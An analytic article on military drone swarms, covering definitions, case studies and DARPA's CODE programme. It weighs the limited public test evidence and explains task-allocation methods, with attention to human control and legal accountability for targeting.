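# Collaborative attack by drone swarms: the DARPA CODE programme and the questions of command, control and accountability

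## What makes a group of drones act as a unit

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed systems that pursue a shared task by exchanging information or observing one another and adjusting their actions in response. Several armed forces have demonstrated swarms and at least one has reportedly used one in combat, though much of the public record consists of press releases and company claims. The best-documented early attempt to build a swarm for search and attack was CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in 2015 and concluded in 2019.

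In everyday use, "swarm" often means only that many drones are in the air at once. It is hard to tell from video footage whether those drones affect one another's behaviour, but this matters a good deal to anyone trying to work out who chose a target.

### Terms

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, is an aircraft with no person on board (older documents call it "unmanned"). A remote pilot, software, or both together may fly it. Autonomy is a system's capacity to carry out a function without a person directing each step. It varies by function, so a drone can navigate by itself while its pilot chooses the target.

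An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Watts gave a similarly broad definition in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament. He also quoted a far stricter one from British military doctrine, since withdrawn, which required a fully autonomous weapon to understand "higher-level intent". A missile that finds and attacks a tank on its own could meet the broad definition but fall far short of the withdrawn one, so a statement that a country has no autonomous weapons means little unless it specifies which definition it uses.

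A denied environment is an area where an opponent blocks or degrades communications, satellite navigation or access. The usual example is jamming, which overwhelms a radio link with noise.

Three phrases describe a person's role in the use of force. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only if a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person monitoring it intervenes. With a human out of the loop, it attacks and nobody can intervene. These phrases are imprecise, because an officer who approves each strike and an officer who approves a whole afternoon's mission could both claim to be in the loop.

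International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and order attacks. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, not at civilian property or civilians who take no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires them to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Burak Oktenli argues in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) that these duties bind a commander who uses a swarm exactly as they bind one who orders an artillery strike. Rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when, where and against whom it may use weapons, can be stricter than the law but not looser.

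### A test for coordination between drones

An attacker can launch many drones together and let each fly its own route. People can also coordinate the drones by timetable, by radio, or by watching a shared map and telling each pilot what to do. In a third case, the drones coordinate with one another without a person relaying information between them. All three may look the same from the ground.

In *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for a European network of arms control think tanks, Verbruggen (2019) defined a swarm by its internal communication and coordination. She suggested the term "proto-swarms" for attacks that use many systems at once without them. Her distinction can be applied to a particular case by asking whether one drone's action changes because of what another drone senses, does or loses. If one drone is lost during an attack and all the others would carry on as before,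 they are not acting as a unit, however many there are. If a pilot notices the loss and sends a replacement, people are coordinating the drones.

Reacting to one another is too weak a test of whether drones act as a unit, because two drones that swerve to avoid a collision would pass it. It also helps to ask which actions they change. A drone may adjust its spacing, search area or target in response to its neighbours, but only a change of target directly affects whom or what the group strikes.

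Official and expert sources do not consistently use this test. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set a minimum of three drones in *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023). According to ASIS International's *Drone Swarms*, the GAO's least sophisticated level of swarm includes vehicles that human operators control individually. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes swarms as software and hardware that let a single operator control multiple platforms, a definition centred on the ratio of people to machines.

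Bates and Quick (2025) use a strict definition of a swarm in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, and wrote that they had found no true drone swarm anywhere. A hundred drones under one operator do not count, and neither does a group that follows a leader. The drones must keep a shared picture of the situation, decide jointly what to do next, and continue to do both as drones and communication links fail. Bates runs a company that licenses software of roughly this kind to national security customers, so she has a commercial interest in claiming that everyone else's product falls short. That interest does not invalidate the engineering distinction. However, a group with a leader can be tightly coordinated, and it would be odd to exclude it from a discussion of who is responsible for what a group does.

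### Hard cases

In a fully pre-programmed light show, hundreds of drones draw a moving picture in the sky, each flying a stored path in time with the rest. If one fails, the picture has a gap. The drones do not respond to one another, so the show fails the test. The GAO nevertheless gives light shows as an example of the simple missions to which swarms are currently limited, while Bates and Quick reject them as swarms outright. The stricter reading is the useful one here because all the coordination takes place on the ground before take-off.

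In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with small drones that its security service, the SBU, had smuggled close to them. The President of Ukraine's *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025) puts the number at 117 drones, "with a corresponding number of drone operators involved". Oktenli, who puts it at roughly 100, relies on reports of one pilot per drone and calls the operation a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy. In Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), the head of the SBU said that each operative handled his own sector of work and did not know about the work of the others. He may have meant the wider team rather than the pilots, but if he included the pilots, they hardly coordinated with one another during the attack because the planners had done that for them over the preceding eighteen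 months.

Accounts differ on how much the drones in Operation Spiderweb relied on artificial intelligence. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, quotes an SBU statement that some drones lost their signal in flight and used artificial intelligence to continue along a preplanned route, and that the warhead then detonated automatically on contact with a designated target. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes more modest automation, in which open-source autopilot software kept drones on their paths when pilots briefly lost contact. Winberg, in *We Have the Technology*, examined footage the SBU released and saw pilots steering drones onto valuable targets after GPS-assisted flight along planned routes, but no sign of an AI targeting system.

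Outsiders cannot tell how many of the Spider's Web drones finished the attack without a pilot, and official accounts of the operation deserve some caution. President Zelensky claimed more than forty aircraft, while Janes counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged from video and satellite imagery. But the number of drones that flew without a pilot does not affect whether they acted as a unit, because a drone that loses its link and carries on alone is no more coordinated with the others, even though it is more autonomous. Nothing in these accounts describes one drone changing course because of another, so Spider's Web was an attack in which people coordinated many drones.

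**Brimstone**, a British anti-armour missile in service since 2005, is a harder case because a salvo does divide up its targets. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from *The Economist*, places it among the simplest kinds of swarm, in which one missile attacks the highest-priority target, the next attacks the second-highest, and so on. The trade publication Army Technology also says that onboard algorithms reduce the chance of two missiles hitting the same vehicle.

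Experts disagree about how Brimstone missiles divide up targets. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, says that they communicate with each other to avoid hitting the same one. But in a Royal Air Force briefing, *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, Mulholland (2006) explained that against a column of vehicles each missile's target depends on the number of weapons and the order of release, and he listed a data link only among future improvements. On that account, the third missile would go for its own target even if the other two had crashed. The briefing is the better evidence because Mulholland was his squadron's weapons leader and was describing the original version, which Bronk was also discussing. That version of Brimstone fails the test of acting as a unit because the missiles share out targets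 by a rule settled before launch, and none of them adjusts to what happens to the others.

MBDA, which makes Brimstone, has since shown what passing would involve. At the Farnborough air show in July 2024, FlightGlobal reported, it used a simulator to demonstrate four linked missiles with four targets. When one missile stopped communicating, the software in the other three treated it as lost and reassigned the targets so that the most important one stayed covered. This was a simulation by a manufacturer with a product to sell, but it illustrates the difference in principle.

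Drones can also coordinate without radio. The *Economist* article describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that has wings of different colours so that the drones can recognise one another by sight. If the drone behind detects that the one ahead has missed, it takes over the target. This passes the test for acting as a unit, but a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may go out of turn and take the drones behind it along.

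In October 2016 three US Navy fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake, California. *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration* lists collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing", meaning that the group adjusts when it loses members, among the swarm's behaviours. William Roper, who directed the Pentagon office responsible, said that every Perdix communicated with every other, and that the swarm had no leader and could adapt to drones entering or leaving.

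If the developer's description is accurate, Perdix passes more clearly than any other case here, but that description concerns formation and membership. The announcement reports no attack, and the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* gives the purpose as low-altitude surveillance "and other missions". Three years later, Verbruggen noted that outdoor swarm demonstrations in general tended to assume good communications and to simplify the environment or shrink the swarm.

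Roper also stressed that humans would always be in the loop in the Pentagon's future battle network. No person could approve every adjustment that 103 drones make to one another in flight, so he must have meant some larger decision, perhaps about the mission or the use of weapons, though the announcement does not define it.

In Defense One's *Israel's Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, wrote that Israel had used a true drone swarm in combat in Gaza in May 2021, a world first, though his account of what happened is more cautious. He writes that a small number of drones from the Israeli manufacturer Elbit seem to have coordinated their searches and passed information to an app, which combined it with other intelligence. Mortars and ground-based missiles were also part of the strikes. He found no indication that the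 swarm decided whom to kill. Defense Update, a trade publication, reports that a single paratroop company carried out more than 30 missions and that targets were assessed at the company's command post, but it also says the drones could carry out attacks themselves.

According to UAS Vision, the Israeli drone expert Tal Inbar told reporters that it was not clear whether these were the first swarm attacks. The *Economist* article notes that how the drones communicated also remains unclear. This matters because the group passes the test for searching if a drone moved to a new area because another had already covered the old one, but not if soldiers with tablets assigned the areas. The public record does not show which happened. In either case, people took part in assessing targets, according to the accounts that describe that step.

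### Why armed forces want coordinated groups

The most ordinary reason to make drones act as a unit is to save labour. According to the *Economist* article, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a pre-programmed path. Spider's Web needed about as many operators as aircraft. An army that wants thousands of drones in the air cannot keep adding people at that rate, and would much prefer a single mission commander who gives the group its task and supervises it.

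Jamming is another reason, because a remotely piloted drone depends on its link to the operator. Oktenli points to a steady move towards onboard autonomy in Ukraine as electronic warfare cuts that link. A drone working alone can still follow its route, as some apparently did over Russia, but only drones that still have short-range contact with their neighbours can use what the others have found. Verbruggen adds that decentralised swarms, which have no central planner, rely less on constant communication with the operator and need less bandwidth.

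If a group can hand a lost drone's task to another member, its commander can accept some losses, especially when the drones are cheap. Verbruggen contrasts this with the decades in which European armed forces bought increasingly advanced weapons that cost so much per unit that they could field only a few. Large numbers also strain defences. Kallenborn cites a 2012 simulation by the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a destroyer and four got through. This result mostly supports using more drones, but coordination could also let the surviving drones go where they are still needed.

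In Verbruggen's analysis, the qualities that make a swarm attractive also make it harder for a person to control. The decentralised designs that best resist jamming are less predictable than centralised ones, and cheap drones have poorer sensors and less computing power.

For most of the strikes in Spider's Web, an investigator could look for the pilot who steered a particular drone into a particular aircraft. In a group that passes the test, a drone may turn towards a target because a second drone detected the target and a third, previously assigned to it, has stopped transmitting. No person ordered that turn, though one person ordered the mission and another wrote the rule by which the group reassigns its tasks, perhaps years earlier and with no particular target in view. An investigator would have to establish what each of them decided.

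## What the CODE programme set out to do and what it demonstrated

DARPA aimed in CODE to write software for aircraft that the US armed forces already owned, so that a group of aircraft could do things that none could do alone. Almost all the public evidence of the results comes from DARPA's own announcements. These describe the tests in some detail but contain hardly any measurements, so judging how much the programme demonstrated takes some care.

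### The problem DARPA wanted to solve

DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) explained that most US military drones needed constant control by a pilot and a sensor operator, plus many analysts. This made drones expensive to use in large numbers and left all these people dependent on radio links.

DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)*, a notice inviting companies to early programme meetings, covers cruise missiles and decoys as well as drones. DARPA thought that missiles lacked the flexibility to adapt to a changing situation and that drones depended on their crews to adapt. Both tended to work in isolation, relying on distant assets for navigation, communication and information about targets even when another aircraft nearby could have helped.

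DARPA's answer was to have the aircraft work together. An aircraft with a long-range sensor could locate a target for one without, several could view the same object from different angles, and an aircraft that still had a position fix could help a nearby one that did not. A commander could then combine several simpler aircraft instead of depending on one that carried every capability and whose loss would be "potentially catastrophic".

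The 2015 announcement proposed that one person would command six or more aircraft at once. Jean-Charles Ledé, then DARPA's programme manager for CODE, compared the aircraft to wolves, which hunt in packs with little communication. DARPA's web page for the programme, *CODE*, describes a broader aim, in which one commander directs every uncrewed vehicle that a mission requires, but it gives no number to check a test against. In both versions, the aircraft would recommend actions and the supervisor would approve or reject them.

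Lost radio links were one reason to hand decisions to software. Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim (2017), in *The DARPA CODE White Force Network*, a conference paper by people involved in CODE's testing, added that the missions would be too complex for a person to respond fast enough. If jamming were the only problem, the commander could resume making the decisions as soon as the link came back, but even a perfect link would not help much if a person were too slow.

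### From simulation to China Lake

CODE was already in its first phase, which took place in simulation, when DARPA announced the programme in January 2015. In DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), Ledé said that the simulations had demonstrated the potential value of collaborative autonomy and that the programme had selected about 20 autonomous behaviours to develop. DARPA did not list the behaviours or give figures from the simulations in the 2016 announcement.

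DARPA awarded Phase 2 contracts to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Six smaller organisations that had developed supporting technologies in Phase 1, among them SRI International and Soar Technology, were to work with them. The sums were modest by military standards. Air & Space Forces Magazine put Lockheed Martin's Phase 2 award at $7.4 million. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists $28.8 million for CODE in the 2017 financial year, $30.1 million in 2018 and a requested $8 million in 2019. By comparison, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $147 million in the 2019 financial year for Tactical Boost Glide, a hypersonic weapon project.

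Both teams flew at China Lake, the Navy's weapons test station in California, using the RQ-23 Tigershark, an uncrewed aircraft. CODE's hardware and software controlled its direction, altitude, speed and sensors. According to DARPA's description of a video about the flights, reproduced in Hoffman (2018), each team flew two real aircraft with four virtual ones. The aircraft navigated without GPS, changed formation, and found and engaged ground targets using their own and one another's sensors. The group also adapted when it lost aircraft or met unexpected threats.

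On that description, the programme had met most of its goals by the end of Phase 2. Ledé was more careful in DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), saying that the flights had "exceeded their objectives to stand up the infrastructure" and had shown promising progress towards collaborative autonomy. DARPA likewise said the flights validated the software architecture and the test-support framework. The China Lake flights are therefore better evidence of CODE's ability to steer real aircraft, and of a working test apparatus, than of how well a group could attack.

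DARPA chose Raytheon to finish the software in Phase 3. It gave no public reason in the announcement for preferring Raytheon to Lockheed Martin.

### Two test series at Yuma

The Phase 3 flights took place at Yuma Proving Ground, a US Army range in Arizona. They were live/virtual/constructive tests, which combine real vehicles with simulated vehicles, threats and effects. Scott Wierzbanowski had become programme manager by then.

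DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (November 2018) describes a three-week test series in which up to six live and 24 virtual aircraft stood in for strike aircraft. A human mission commander gave them objectives. The aircraft then worked together to navigate, search, and locate and engage targets protected by a simulated integrated air defence system, a network of sensors and weapons that defends an area against aircraft. The targets included both planned ones and "pop-up" ones that the group found during the mission.

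Wierzbanowski said that the tests denied the aircraft communications and GPS for extended periods. The commander supervised the aircraft at first, and when the link degraded or failed, they continued towards the mission's objectives without live human direction. It is unclear whether the commander's original order covered a target that nobody had yet found.

By DARPA's account, CODE meets the test for acting as a unit in how the aircraft handled targets, as well as in their spacing and search areas. DARPA says the aircraft shared information, divided the mission's objectives among themselves and made coordinated tactical decisions. However, it did not describe any specific instance, such as one aircraft taking over a target because another had dropped out, so the public has to rely on the developer's summary, as it does with Perdix.

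The final demonstration came in February 2019. DARPA (2019) reported that six Tigersharks took off one by one while the team followed them on a map, along with up to 14 virtual aircraft, from an operations centre beside the runway. The team made four runs, introducing virtual targets, threats and countermeasures to see how the swarm coped. According to DARPA, the swarm achieved its objectives even without communications or GPS.

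DARPA said that existing drones reverted to their last programmed mission when they lost contact with their operators, whereas a group equipped with CODE could share information and respond to new targets or threats. Wierzbanowski said the most challenging part of the programme was keeping the aircraft working together in degraded conditions.

DARPA had planned to make this demonstration fairly demanding. It said in its 2019 budget document that the scenario would include several unexpected events and limited advance knowledge of where the opposing "red team" was and how it would fight. The 2016 plan had also called for an "active, unpredictable adversary". These conditions matter because software that does well in a scenario its developers have rehearsed can do badly in a new one. In its report on the four runs, DARPA does not say how much the CODE team knew beforehand or whether a person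 played the opponent.

Even the number of aircraft is uncertain. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* gives the February group 24 simulated aircraft, not 14. The laboratory built the test system and so should know the number, but 24 is also DARPA's figure for the series announced in November 2018. The laboratory's description of what the aircraft did closely follows DARPA's wording in that announcement, so the number may have come from there too. The discrepancy makes little difference to what the demonstration showed, though a published test report would presumably have resolved it.

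### Which parts of the tests were real

Scheidt and colleagues give the most useful public explanation of how the tests worked. In 2017, when the flights were still at China Lake, they described the White Force Network, a system DARPA later used at Yuma.

Software on the ground simulated jamming without transmitting any noise. It created an imaginary jammer and calculated which aircraft were close enough to be affected. If one of those aircraft received a message, a module on board intercepted it before CODE could process it. To simulate the loss of GPS, the system added a growing error to the position that CODE received. This imitated the drift of inertial navigation, in which an aircraft works out its position from its own movements.

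When DARPA wrote that communications were offline, it most likely meant that the CODE software was not receiving messages. The test staff still had a working link to the aircraft, which the system needed to update the simulation. This arrangement is sensible for testing experimental aircraft, but it simplifies jamming. A real link may work for some messages and fail for others, or deliver them late. The 2017 version also simplified GPS loss, which depended only on an aircraft's distance from the jammer, though the developers expected that they might add more realistic physics later.

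Simulated targets posed another difficulty because the aircraft's real sensors could not detect them. Scheidt and colleagues planned to solve this in the next phase by adding the simulated targets to the output of the aircraft's automatic target recognition software. CODE would then receive each target's identity and location directly. If the Yuma tests used this method, as planned, the group never had to pick those targets out of an image or distinguish them from similar objects. It could therefore complete a mission without anyone learning how often it would have mistaken a lorry for a missile launcher.

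The engagements were also simulated. Under the 2017 plan, if the ground software calculated that a simulated weapon had destroyed a real target vehicle, the onboard module would remove that vehicle from the aircraft's later detections, even though it was still standing on the range. In combat, a damaged vehicle stays where it is and may look intact, so a group of aircraft would have to assess whether its attack had succeeded before deciding whether to attack again.

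DARPA described the targets in the February 2019 tests as virtual. For the earlier Yuma series, it described the air defences as simulated but did not say what the targets were, so some may have been real vehicles. Real vehicles would have given the aircraft's sensors something to recognise, but DARPA did not report how well the sensors recognised targets.

There were good reasons to test this way. Scheidt and colleagues argued that a test of autonomy may need hundreds or even thousands of independent participants, and that using only live ones would probably be too expensive and unsafe. For example, they asked whether a test of a drone's ability to avoid a student in a hang-glider should use an actual student. *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, a US Air Force handbook (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), also recommended combining live and simulated elements and using substitute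 aircraft. It called itself "more of a compass, than a map" and described existing methods for testing autonomy as immature.

The virtual aircraft ran the actual CODE software, so they took full part in dividing tasks among the group. A test with six live and 24 virtual aircraft could therefore show whether 30 copies of the software could share information and produce a common plan, which was CODE's main aim. The simulation is much weaker evidence about everything that connects those decisions to the physical world, including sensors, radios and weapons.

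The Tigersharks were substitutes. DARPA said they had about one-tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft for which it intended CODE. Their lower speed would give the software and the commander more time to react. DARPA also scaled the simulated threats to the Tigershark's capabilities, which may have kept the timing realistic, but it did not explain how the scaling worked, so the effect on the results is hard to judge.

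The White Force Network, the safety system used in the tests, was an enhanced version of TACE, a system for testing autonomous aircraft. Livermore and Leonard explained that TACE sits between the autonomy software and the autopilot. If the software is about to take the aircraft out of its permitted area or too close to another, TACE blocks the command and sends the aircraft to a safe waypoint. If CODE's version worked in the same way, the number of times it intervened would be a useful measure of how the software behaved on its own, but DARPA's announcements do not give that number.

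### How much four successful runs can prove

The announcements also omit error rates, the number of engagements, and the number in which the group would have attacked something it should not have.

If the four runs in February 2019 were identical and independent, and none failed, they would rule out only failure rates above about 53 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A system with that failure rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing four runs without a failure (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). A system that failed half the time would have a one in sixteen chance. Ruling out failure rates above 1 per cent would take about 300 consecutive runs without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 5 per cent.

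A defender of the tests could reasonably count engagements instead of runs, since a single run may have included many. If each run had ten engagements, all correct and independent, the limit on the rate of wrong engagements would fall to about 7 per cent, and the three weeks of testing in the earlier series would reduce it further. But the engagements in one run would not have been independent, because the same software was dealing with the same situation. Nobody outside the programme can do the calculation properly without the number of engagements.

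The arithmetic is also favourable to CODE because it is based on zero failures. DARPA claimed that the swarm carried out its mission objectives, but a swarm can do that and still attack something else by mistake.

More runs would help only up to a point, because three hundred successes against a particular set of simulated threats would establish a failure rate only for those threats. Scheidt and colleagues pointed out that a real adversary would watch how the system behaves and design responses that statistical testing is unlikely to reveal. They considered exhaustive testing impossible because the decisions were too complex. They instead described a process that builds up evidence at each stage of development and continues to monitor the system once it is in use.

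DARPA also planned an "independent, fully-informed" modelling and simulation effort to validate the final version of the software, according to its 2019 budget document. This could have covered far more situations than four flights, but DARPA's announcements about CODE do not include the result.

DARPA's research need not remain as obscure as CODE. Fast Lightweight Autonomy, another of the agency's programmes, ran from 2015 to 2018 and developed drones that could fly quickly through unfamiliar, cluttered places without GPS or remote control. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) describes its test methods and summarises the results. CODE has no public equivalent, which limits what outside readers can learn about it. There may be legitimate reasons for this, since the Fast Lightweight Autonomy overview appeared seven years after that programme ended, and navigating around obstacles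 is a less sensitive subject than attacking air defences.

DARPA ran CODE as a research demonstration to find out whether the idea could work, so it would be unfair to judge it by the standards for a weapon entering service. Wierzbanowski himself called the behaviours the aircraft demonstrated "building blocks". The Yuma tests are decent evidence that a group of aircraft can keep dividing up its work after losing contact with its commander, at least when the jamming is simulated, but they are a very poor guide to how often such a group would attack the wrong target.

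### What happened to the software

When DARPA's part of the programme ended in 2019, the Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and supports the US Navy's aircraft, took over the software. Stephen Kracinovich, a Navy official responsible for autonomy strategy, told DARPA that the aim was to make the software available across the Department of Defense. If the Army wanted it, for example, his organisation would supply both the software and an environment for developing it further.

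Ledé, who had moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that CODE was easy to transfer between platforms, including crewed aircraft and ground vehicles, and that users could create new tactics relatively easily from one mission to the next. This flexibility is attractive to the armed forces but makes the test results harder to generalise, because a group of different aircraft using new tactics may not behave like the group that flew at Yuma.

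The software was tested on a much faster aircraft, the jet-powered Avenger drone, on 28 October 2020. The drone's US manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI, 2020), reported that CODE controlled its manoeuvres for more than two hours without conventional pilot input. An operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer, and the software coordinated six aircraft, five of them virtual, in a search for other aircraft. GA-ASI had written additional functions for this kind of search because CODE's earlier tests had concentrated on ground targets.

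The flight supports Ledé's claim that CODE could move between aircraft. It provides less evidence about collaborative attack. The War Zone's *General Atomics Avenger Drone Flew An Autonomous Air-To-Air Mission Using An AI* described a mock search for aerial threats and noted that the company had not disclosed where it took place. With only one real aircraft, the flight could not test whether several jets can coordinate over real radio links. GA-ASI did not report cutting off the aircraft's communications or GPS.

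CODE had a different role in a flight on 12 September 2022, when it and a government messaging standard connected an "AI pilot" to an infrared sensor network. GA-ASI's *Live Fused Tracks for Lockheed Martin Embedded IRST Dynamically Updated Flight Path* (2022) reports that the AI pilot flew the Avenger for close to 30 minutes as part of a swarm of real and simulated aircraft, changing its route to avoid adversaries that the network had detected. GA-ASI had trained the pilot by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error according to a reward.

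So by 2022, in at least one flight, a company had used CODE partly as a framework to which it could add its own decision-making software. No one can tell from the tests at Yuma how that newer software would behave. Scheidt and colleagues had warned that machine learning makes testing harder, because a system that learns may respond differently to the same situation at different times. GA-ASI did not say whether its AI pilot kept learning during flight or used only what it had learned beforehand.

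### A possible successor

More recent US tests use what officials and companies call government reference autonomy. In February 2025, at an Air Force test event in California, GA-ASI flew the Avenger with a government-provided "reference autonomy stack" designed to conduct air-to-air engagements (GA-ASI, 2025). FlightGlobal's *GA-ASI advances Avenger autonomy tests with simulated air-to-air engagement* covers a later flight with what the company called the latest government-reference software. The Avenger tracked an aircraft flown by a human pilot, calculated how to intercept it and simulated firing a weapon without human intervention. GA-ASI said the shot would have destroyed the target, but this is again the developer's own assessment of a single simulated engagement.

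The Air Force also has an Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a common framework that lets it use autonomy software from different suppliers on different aircraft. It is implementing the architecture in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed fighters to operate alongside crewed ones (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*). It has since published the architecture as a technical standard (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*).

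No available source settles whether the current software descends from CODE. It may, since the government owned CODE, its developers made it modular so that other companies could add to it, and GA-ASI flew it on the same type of aircraft. GA-ASI named CODE in its announcements of 2020 and 2022 but not in 2025. In 2025 it thanked the 309th Software Engineering Group, which belongs to the Air Force, whereas DARPA had handed CODE to the Navy. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* attributes the architecture to a consortium that includes the Air Force. That architecture could be based partly on CODE or be new.

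The similarities do not prove much either. Livermore and Leonard were already urging the Air Force in 2020 to own the interfaces in its autonomous systems, so that it would not depend on one contractor for every change. Anyone who took that advice would have built something like CODE in this respect. RTX owns both Raytheon and Collins, which supplies software for the new uncrewed fighters. This common ownership is a reason to ask whether the fighters share software with CODE, but it is not evidence that they do.

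The Navy is also still working on the problem. Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 the Navy's strike planning office and GA-ASI used an Avenger to demonstrate collaborative autonomous mission planning. Even if the Navy or the Air Force documented that its software was derived from CODE, it would have to establish which parts had changed since 2019 before anyone could apply the Yuma results to an aircraft flying today.

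## How a group shares out tasks and reaches a decision

DARPA said that CODE's aircraft divided a mission's objectives among themselves, but did not explain how in its announcements. Engineers can use several methods, and the choice affects what happens when a drone stops transmitting and when a person can still change the result. They must also choose a composition rule, which combines individual drones' readings or choices into one group action. This rule strongly affects how often the group picks the wrong target.

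In *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes four ways to coordinate a swarm. A central planner can assign every task, a hierarchy of leaders can pass tasks down, the drones can negotiate as equals, or each drone can react to its neighbours. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a similar scheme in *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). They expect real systems to mix these methods. For example, a group might share data by negotiation but take its route from a leader.

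### A planner or a leader

Under central planning, each drone sends its sensor data to a planner, which plans for the whole group and assigns each drone a task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where the control centre coordinates and the pilots carry out its instructions. The planner is normally one of the drones. They add that if a person did the planning, the group would arguably no longer be a swarm.

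Central planning is probably the easiest for a person to supervise. The whole plan is in one place before any drone acts on it, so a commander with a working link can read, change or reject it. It also needs the most radio capacity, because everything travels to the centre and back. Scharre adds that a detailed central plan can be brittle when the situation changes quickly.

If a group loses its planner, it receives no more tasks. Designers can prepare for this by fixing an order of succession. In Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's examples, the job passes to the drone with the lowest tail number or to the one flying highest, provided it can do the planning. But if the planner survives and only a link fails, half the group may appoint a new planner while the old one goes on directing the other half, and both planners may send a drone to search the same valley.

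In a hierarchy, the commander sends orders to several leader drones, each of which directs a few others. Losing one leader disrupts only the drones it directs, but each added layer delays orders. The commander deals with fewer machines but learns about most of the group only through the leaders.

Leadership can also be much simpler. The *Economist* article in The Straits Times describes a group of drones from the Ukrainian company Swarmer that reportedly had its first success in September 2025. It consists of one scout and two bombers, with a single operator. The operator uses the scout to identify a target once, and the bombers rely on that identification to attack it automatically.

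### Negotiation between equals

Drones without a leader can exchange messages until they settle on a plan, by voting or by auction. In a task auction, the software on each drone calculates what a task would cost that drone and sends the figure to the others as a bid. The lowest bid wins. Suppose that three drones have to search three areas, one each, and that they bid the number of minutes they would need to get there:

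| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Drone 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Drone 3 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The drones bid for the areas in order, starting with North, which drone 1 wins with a bid of 4 minutes. Drone 3 then wins Centre with a bid of 8 minutes against drone 2's 9, which leaves drone 2 with the 14-minute flight to South and brings the total to 26 minutes. A central planner with all nine flight times would send drone 1 to Centre, drone 2 to North and drone 3 to South, for a total of 20 minutes. The auction did worse because each area went to the lowest bidder regardless of which flight that left for the loser.

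The drones can improve on this by trading areas. If drones 2 and 3 swap, the total falls to 22, and if drones 1 and 2 then swap, it falls to 20. Scharre writes that decentralised groups in general can find very good solutions but may need several rounds, which take time. In larger problems, trading in pairs can also stop before reaching the best plan.

A person can influence this process by choosing which areas go on the list, by approving the result or, less obviously, by deciding what adds to a drone's bid. Suppose that drone 1's route to Centre crosses a town, and the commander has added five minutes to any bid that involves flying over one. The bids for the previous best plan now total 25 minutes, so the better plan is to send drone 1 to North and drone 2 to Centre, for a total of 22. The penalty changed drone 1's destination without the commander giving it an order. Ekelhof and Persi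 Paoli describe a broader version of this called a utility function, which scores every possible action by its penalties and rewards. Whoever sets the scores is making decisions about cases that have not yet come up.

If drone 3 goes silent, the other two can auction South again. Auterion, an American company, claims that its Nemyx software similarly reassigns a lost drone's target to another drone automatically. But a silent drone may not have crashed. If drone 3 has only lost its radio, it will carry on to South, and so will its replacement. This wastes a few minutes in a search, but in an attack it could mean two weapons on one target.

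Negotiation also becomes harder as the group grows. Ten drones form 45 pairs. The 103 Perdix drones, each of which reportedly communicated with every other, formed 5,253. Drones can instead relay messages through their neighbours in a mesh network, but these networks are difficult to scale up. According to the *Economist* article, that is largely why some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away.

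### Local rules and emergent behaviour

Drones can coordinate without sending one another messages. Each follows a few rules about what to do when its neighbours turn, slow down or disappear, as starlings do in a flock. Scharre points out that jamming the radio has no direct effect on such a group, and that an enemy cannot cripple it by destroying its controller because it has none. If one drone crashes, those around it adjust, and the rest don't have to detect the loss. However, smoke or darkness might disrupt this group as jamming disrupts groups that rely on radio, because the drones have to observe one another.

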